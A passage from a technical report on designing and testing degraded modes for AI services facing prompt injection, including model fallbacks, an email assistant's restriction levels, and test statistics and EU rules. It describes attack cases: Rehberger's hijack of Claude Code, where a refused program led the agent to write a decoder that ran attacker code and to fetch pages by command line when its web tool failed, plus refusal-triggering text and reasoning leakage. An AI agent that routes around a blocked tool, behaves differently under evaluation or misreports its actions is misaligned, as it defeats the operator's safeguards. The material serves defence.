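| Fable 5 to Opus 5 | A biology flag | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 | A cybersecurity flag | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | The user retries after a security delay | 20.0% | 43.9% |

Whether switching models helps an attacker depends on the subject of the flag. An attacker who wants a model more vulnerable to injection would do better to write about hacking, because a page about biological viruses would bring in a model that resists injection slightly better than Fable 5 does.

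The gap may be smaller on other tests, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, rates it as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 against malicious attacks on agents. The gap may be larger for newer models, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, while cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 still go to Opus 4.8.

A benchmark average is also a poor guide to how a model will handle an attack written for it. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 5.5% of benchmark cases and in every one of veganmosfet's runs. An attacker who knows which model the system switches to can prepare for that model in advance, and this may matter more than the difference in the averages. This is an inference, since measuring the effect would require running the same tailored attack with and without the switch.

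### Checking whether a switch is needed

An AI service could use a fix similar to the browser one. Before it changes models, it can rerun the classifier on only the user's messages. If they pass, the service can remove the fetched text and stay on the stronger model. If they don't, it switches models and marks the conversation as a fallback, and the tool server refuses to send messages or run downloaded code for any marked conversation.

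This would have stopped the attack in veganmosfet's experiment at the first step, because the user had only asked for a summary. The user would also have lost part of that summary. Someone who wants a security report summarised needs the text the classifier flagged, and for that task a weaker model without tools is a reasonable compromise.

Routers need a similar check. A router is software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, usually to save money. Routing doesn't depend on suspecting an attack, but an outsider may be able to influence it if the router takes fetched text into account. According to the table, an attacker who got a request moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna would more than double their chance of success. The operator can base routing only on the user's request and can give the cheap model fewer tools.

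Sometimes an attacker can pick the weaker model. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes an attack on the encrypted reasoning that AI companies return to developers. Researchers took a block of reasoning from a strong model, passed it to a weaker model from the same company and jailbroke that model into printing it. This worked because every model in a family could decrypt the same blocks. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies. A related problem arises when a fallback model inherits a whole conversation, because everything in it is then only as safe as the weaker model. It makes sense to pass on only what the fallback needs to answer.

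### A refusal that led to something worse

A refusal is a small-scale degraded mode, because the agent gives up one action and continues with the rest of the task. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker can plan for this behavior.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes the attack, which targeted Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. The user asked for a summary of a web page. The page led Claude to download an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the unknown program, as Rehberger expected, and wrote its own decoder instead. That decoder automatically loaded the attacker's code from another file in the archive. Rehberger tried three versions five times each, and they worked in 60% to 80% of runs. The exact rate is uncertain with so few runs, but the attack clearly wasn't a fluke.

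Claude was right to refuse the program, but it should not have kept working in a folder full of the attacker's files on the assumption that whatever it did next would be safer than what it had refused.

Willison (2026) describes a second failure in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier, which had let the program start, blocked the command.

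Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". That description is fair, but two weeks earlier the company had made auto mode the default and published results that suggested much stronger protection. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Both results can be right because, as a commenter pointed out to Willison, Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction in Rehberger's attack, so a test of resistance to such instructions could easily miss it. The test also didn't include Opus 4.8, the model used after a cybersecurity flag.

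Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and none of the user's passwords or private files. This is probably the most useful of the available measures, because it doesn't depend on predicting the agent's next step. Three narrower rules would help as well:

- When the agent refuses a file, the service quarantines everything else that came from the same source before the agent continues.
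- The agent may always stop a process that it started itself.
- A substitute tool has the same limits as the tool it replaces.

The last rule matters because Rehberger and veganmosfet both made Claude's usual web tool fail, and Claude then fetched pages through the command line. Agents that drop a protection when its tool breaks behave in much the same way.

### Text meant to stop an AI from looking

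An attacker may also trigger a refusal to keep an AI from examining something. Suppose a company uses a model to screen suspicious files. A criminal could add text about a forbidden subject to a piece of malware so that the model refuses to read further. If the screening software records a refusal as "nothing found", the malware gets through.

The refusals that delayed Hugging Face's investigation, and Claude's old test string, show that text in a file can have this effect, but neither case involved malware built to avoid inspection. Causing a refusal may also be a poor way to hide malware, since few harmless files cause one.

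A refusal means that nobody has inspected the file, so the software should mark the file "not checked" and hold it for another tool or a person to inspect. The software could also treat the refusal as weak evidence that the file is malicious, but a security team's own files would then cause many false alarms.

### What each attacker gains from each level

Designers of AI services can extend SPARTA's check for spacecraft by asking, for every transition into, between or out of degraded modes, what each kind of attacker would gain from causing it.

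Suppose the email assistant also reads incoming mail and warns about likely scams. The table covers three attackers. The thief wants private mail, the saboteur wants to disrupt the user's work, and the fraudster wants a fake invoice to reach the user without a warning.

| Level | Thief | Saboteur | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: full service | Every way out of the account is open, subject to the guardrails | Can try to get mail deleted or false messages sent | Gains nothing, because the assistant reads the invoice and can warn the user |
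| 1: nothing leaves the account | Has to get the user to send a draft or click a link | Can still try to get mail deleted, and sending takes longer | Gains nothing |
| 2: read-only | Has to get the user to copy something out of the chat | Can no longer get mail deleted, but costs the user drafts and sorting | Gains a little, because the assistant can warn but can't move the invoice to the junk folder |
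| 3: AI off | Gains nothing through the assistant | Gains the loss of the whole assistant | Gains the most, because the invoice arrives with no check by the assistant |

Each level is worse for the thief than the one before, as intended, but better for the fraudster. Say the assistant warns about 90% of scams, and the fraudster sends 100 fake invoices that get past the ordinary spam filter. With the AI on, 10 of them arrive without a warning. If the fraudster first sends a message that puts the recipients' assistants at Level 3, all 100 arrive without one.

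The flaw is that Level 3 delivers unread messages as though the assistant had read them and found nothing wrong. The operator can repair it like this:

1. While the AI is off, the service labels every new message "not checked for scams".
2. Ordinary code holds messages from new senders if they contain a link, an attachment or payment details. The user can see the sender and subject, and can release a message after reading a warning.
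3. Everything else arrives at once, so a carer's reply about a dose of medicine isn't delayed.
4. When the AI returns, a model without tools reads the held messages in separate sessions. The message that set off Level 3 goes to a person instead.

With the repair, a saboteur who triggers Level 3 also delays some mail from strangers, which would hurt a sales team more than most. Letting users release messages themselves keeps the delay short, but a hurried user may release the fake invoice too. Holding all mail would stop the fraudster more reliably, but it would let the saboteur hold up the whole inbox, so it is probably the worse choice for most offices. Neither version stops an invoice sent from a real supplier's stolen mailbox unless the user pays attention to the label.

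The return to full service needs the same check. If the service queues the messages it blocked at Level 1 and sends them when Level 0 returns, the thief only has to wait for the restriction to end. The service should instead turn them into drafts and ask the user to decide again whether to send each one.

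## Testing a degraded mode and judging it ready

Labels for unchecked mail, queues of held messages and switches for each tool add code that rarely runs, so bugs in it can go unnoticed for years. For this reason, Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a 2019 essay by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Its main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon had started showing up-to-date shipping speeds on its product pages, using a supply chain database that couldn't handle the website's traffic. Each web server therefore kept a local cache of recent answers and queried the database directly if the cache failed.

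Amazon's web servers had a fallback that queried the database for shipping speeds when their caches failed. It worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every web server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

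A test that broke one cache would have passed, since the fault appeared only when many machines failed together. AWS also concludes more generally that a fallback usually makes the service worse in some way just when something else has gone wrong, because engineers would use the fallback all the time if it were good enough.

Instead of adding a fallback, Amazon's engineers prefer to make the main path more reliable, let the calling software retry, or send servers the data they need in advance. They may also run both paths all the time and use answers from each, so neither goes untested. If a fallback is essential, they use it in production as often as they can.

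The essay describes one outage in detail and doesn't count the fallbacks that worked, which people seldom write up. But its advice comes from long experience with very large systems, and its argument about hidden faults applies to any code that rarely runs.

### When the cause is an attacker

Most of Amazon's alternatives are for components that stop working. During an attack on the email assistant, every component may work perfectly, including the mail tool that sends the manager's private messages to a stranger. Adding reliability doesn't help, because a retry gives the attacker another chance and a second copy of the assistant would read the same white paragraph. The operator has to remove part of the service instead.

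Removing a capability is also a smaller change than replacing it. At Level 1, where nothing leaves the account, the assistant reads and drafts with its usual code, and only the block on sending is new. AWS's criticism applies more strongly to a fallback model and to Level 3, which turns the AI off, because both replace part of the service.

The operator doesn't use the restricted version all the time because full service is worth more while attacks are unlikely, and less once suspicion passes the threshold. But it is still worth considering whether to restrict each capability permanently. For example, users would lose very little if the assistant could never add a forwarding rule, so the operator could remove that ability for good and have one less switch to test.

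Sending data in advance can make an agent harder to stop. AWS gives its cloud servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that issues the credentials fails. An agent with such a credential could also keep working for hours after the operator tried to stop it. It seems safer to store each level's restrictions on the tool server in advance and check permission at every call.

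### Using the degraded path every day

Under the invented figures for the email assistant, reading any outside content justifies Level 1, so that level would run all day. A single flag justifies Level 2, the read-only level, and about 1% of sessions get a flag. Faults in either level should therefore be noticed fairly quickly.

Level 3, the fallback model and any switch that restricts everyone at once are used less often. Of these, the switch is most like Amazon's caches. Operators can't tell from watching sessions enter Level 2 one by one what will happen when 100,000 enter it in the same minute.

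The operator has to schedule drills for these cases. At the earlier figure of $100 per session, putting 500 ordinary sessions into Level 3 would cost users $50,000 in lost work, so staff and volunteers make better subjects. The fallback model can answer a small random share of ordinary questions every day, as long as the operator labels each answer with the model that produced it.

### Trying every route to a blocked tool

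Level 1 blocks six kinds of action: sending a message, opening a live web address, issuing an invitation, editing a shared file, adding a forwarding rule and calling another agent. Suppose four parts of the service can request each action: the main agent, a subagent, the code that retries failed requests and a background job. The session may have started before or after the restriction, so there are 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations to test.

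Older sessions matter because some software checks permissions only when a session starts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that attackers can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Anthropic describes a similar fault in the settings for fallback models. If those settings depend on a shared switch or a stored value, they can fall out of sync and leave a request unprotected without warning, so Anthropic advises attaching them to each request.

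Test scripts should call the tool server directly. If testers instead ask the model to send a forbidden message and it declines, they don't learn whether the server would have blocked it. Testers should also count the messages and requests that arrive in a test mailbox and a test website's log, because the agent's report of its actions may be wrong.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
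|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Forbidden actions that took effect ÷ forbidden actions attempted | 2 ÷ 336 = 0.6% |
| Switching delay | Time of the last forbidden action accepted − time of the flag | 10:00:12 − 10:00:00 = 12 seconds |
| Retained function | Essential tasks completed in the mode ÷ the same tasks completed at full service | 180 ÷ 190 = 95% |
| Timely answers | Answers that arrive before the user gives up ÷ requests | 54,000 ÷ 60,000 = 90% |
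| Trigger leverage | Cost to users ÷ cost to the attacker | $5,000 ÷ $50 = 100 |
| Notice comprehension | People who know what happened and what to do next ÷ people asked | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Exit time | Time full service returns − time the exit condition becomes true | 14:08 − 14:00 = 8 minutes |

To measure the switching delay, testers need a script that attempts a forbidden action about every second, because less frequent attempts will make the delay look shorter than it is. The longest delay matters more than the average. If 1,000 sessions each take an action every five seconds, a 30-second delay lets through 6,000 actions. Testers should separately record how long the detector takes to raise the flag after the model reads the text, because a fast switch can't make up for a slow detector.

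The operator should choose the essential tasks before the test, so that nobody removes a task from the list because it failed. For the email assistant, these tasks would include finding a message, summarising a saved page and writing a draft. Testers should also check what the assistant tells the user, since a draft is little use if the assistant says it has sent the message.

A load test needs to send the fallback model as much traffic as an attack would, such as the tenfold rise in the earlier example, and continue after the extra traffic stops, because an overload can outlast its cause (Brooker, 2021). Suppose the fallback model answers 1,000 requests a minute and has 5,000 waiting, so each answer takes five minutes. If users give up after two minutes and another 1,000 requests arrive every minute, the queue never shrinks and nobody reads the answers, even though the dashboard looks normal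 at 1,000 answers a minute. Discarding requests from users who have left would clear the queue.

Trigger leverage is useful for comparing designs, but no value is safe against an attacker willing to spend money just to cause disruption. The operator can give testers a small budget, such as $100, and a week to work, then record how many sessions they cause to be restricted and how severely. The limits on what one source can do should hold throughout the test.

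A notice passes testing if people understand it well enough to act. Testers can show people the notice, then ask whether the message has been sent and how to send it. If 90 out of 100 people answer correctly, the share of all users who would do so in the same test is probably between 83% and 94%. People tend to read more carefully in a test than at work, so it helps to check how many real users send their drafts within an hour.

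The exit test should begin with a session containing items that could be mishandled on exit, such as held messages, a note in memory and the suspicious page in the history. After the exit, the page and the note should be gone and the messages should be drafts. One test should take place while the usual reviewer is away.

### Refusals that look like successes

Ordinary error monitoring misses Claude's refusals because Anthropic's API returns them as successful responses. In a batch, a refused item is marked "succeeded", and Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work. The cyber blocks in OpenAI's API are easier to count because they return an error with its own code.

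Comparing the number of refusals with the number of fallback answers, as Anthropic suggests, can also mislead. Suppose Fable 5 refuses 300 requests and the fallback model answers 240 of them. The fallback also answers 60 later messages that never reach Fable 5 because their conversations have already switched. Both totals are 300, so the gap is zero, but 60 of the refused requests got no answer.

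A more reliable method is to follow each request to its end and divide the number that finish in a refusal by the total. Here that is 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%. Testers can check the monitoring by causing a known number of refusals in test accounts and seeing whether it records all of them.

### What 300 clean trials show

The 300 clean attempts suggested earlier for testing a fix come from a general formula. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that would still produce a clean run 1 time in 20:

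p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for more than 30 trials. So 300 clean trials support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

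The University of York teaches a stricter version that uses 2.5% instead of 5%. The limit is then about 3.7/n, and claiming "below 1%" takes 368 clean trials. Either version is reasonable if the operator chooses it before testing.

If one attempt gets through, the operator should fix the fault and start counting again. Repeating the test without a fix until it passes would be misleading. With a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 5% chance that no attempt gets through in a run of 300, but a 40% chance that this happens at least once in ten such runs.

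The rule also gives little information about routes that testers tried only a few times. Seven attempts at each of the 48 combinations make 336 trials, and if all are clean, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is below 1%. But for any single combination, seven clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. This matters more for a model, which may resist an instruction six times and follow it on the seventh, than for ordinary code, which generally gives the same answer every time.

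Attempts that resemble each other count for less. If testers write ten attacks and reword each 30 times, the 300 results are not independent, because a defence that stops one version will probably stop the others. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 19, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 14%. Likewise, ARGUS's 576 clean runs would put the limit near 0.5% if they were independent, but they repeated the same 12 tasks.

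An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption more seriously, because they study each failure and change the next attempt, so the chance of success doesn't stay fixed at p. A defence might stop all but one in a million randomly chosen messages and still fail every time an attacker who has found that message sends it. This is probably why so many published defences with near-zero failure rates failed when researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

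More random trials can't fix this. The operator should instead hire people who know how the defence works to attack it, then report how much effort they spent and what they got, for example that three testers spent 40 hours each and extracted no private text. That result doesn't translate into a percentage, but it covers the kind of attack that matters most.

The model may also behave differently in tests than in use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may act differently when someone is evaluating them, and that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. Drills in the live service, with test accounts that look like ordinary ones, should reduce this problem.

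### Legal duties in the European Union

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are directly relevant to degraded modes, and both apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but an assistant that screens job applications might be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the most powerful general-purpose models have separate requirements under Article 55.

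Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or use a stop procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state." This doesn't require a mode with reduced service. A service would arguably not be in a safe state if it stopped the email assistant but then delivered mail the assistant hadn't read as though it had passed a scam check.

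Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must also be resilient to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they behave. Redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", is an optional way of meeting the first duty. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting a system when certain anomalies occur. A provider can therefore comply without a degraded mode, though it would need another way to resist attacks.

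These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 delayed them:

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the lack of finished technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until those standards exist, providers have little official guidance on how much testing is enough.

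### Government advice

Governments have also published advice that is more specific than the Act but creates no legal duties of its own. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cyber security agency issued with eight partner agencies in December 2025, covers AI in systems that control physical processes, such as water treatment and power generation. It recommends:

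- mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control
- thresholds for doing so when the AI's performance or safety falls too low
- tests on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production
- incident plans that cover both attacks on the AI and its failure

CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. Level 3 has the same weakness, because a support team that hasn't answered mail by hand for a year may be slow when the AI is turned off. A drill should test the people as well as the software.

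The 2026 guidance on agents applies more closely to the email assistant. It recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, keeping some functions running when others fail, and testing incident procedures. It also suggests chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds, and recommends that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. The guidance doesn't explain how to choose between stopping and continuing with fewer functions, and it doesn't give pass marks for the tests.

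The same agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that reads private mail. Many organisations will use one anyway, and for them the advice on restrictions and drills is probably the most useful part.

### Acceptance checklist for the email assistant

These pass marks are judgements for the invented assistant, and an operator with more at stake should tighten them. The operator should repeat the tests after adding a tool, changing a model or rewriting a notice. Each test is for Level 1 unless marked otherwise.

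| Check | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked routes | Scripts try all 48 combinations, seven times each | No forbidden action takes effect in 336 attempts |
| Skilled attackers | Three testers who know the design spend 40 hours each | No private text leaves the account |
| Start for one session | Trigger the mode in 300 sessions while a script tries to send | No message leaves after the flag |
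| Start for everyone | Use the master switch in five drills | Every server refuses to send within 60 seconds |
| Essential functions | Run 200 reading, search and drafting tasks | At least 95% of the number completed at full service |
| Honest reports | Ask the assistant to send 300 messages that the server will block | It never reports a message as sent |
| Load | Send the fallback model ten times its usual traffic for an hour | 99% of answers arrive within 30 seconds, and normal speed returns within 10 minutes of the test ending |
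| Cheap triggers | Give outside testers $100 and a week | No single source turns the AI off or restricts a session that hasn't read its text |
| Notices | Show the notice to 100 users | At least 90 know that the message hasn't gone and how to send it |
| Monitoring | Cause 100 refusals in test accounts | All 100 appear in the count, and an alert arrives within five minutes |
| Human stop | Ask someone on duty to stop the assistant using only the written instructions | It stops within two minutes, with a record of any unfinished action |
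| AI off | Run Level 3 for an hour with staff and volunteers | All new mail carries the "not checked" label, and 95% of people can send an urgent message by hand within five minutes |
| Exit | Restore 50 sessions that contain held messages and planted text | Full service returns within 10 minutes of the exit condition, no held message goes out by itself, and no planted text remains |
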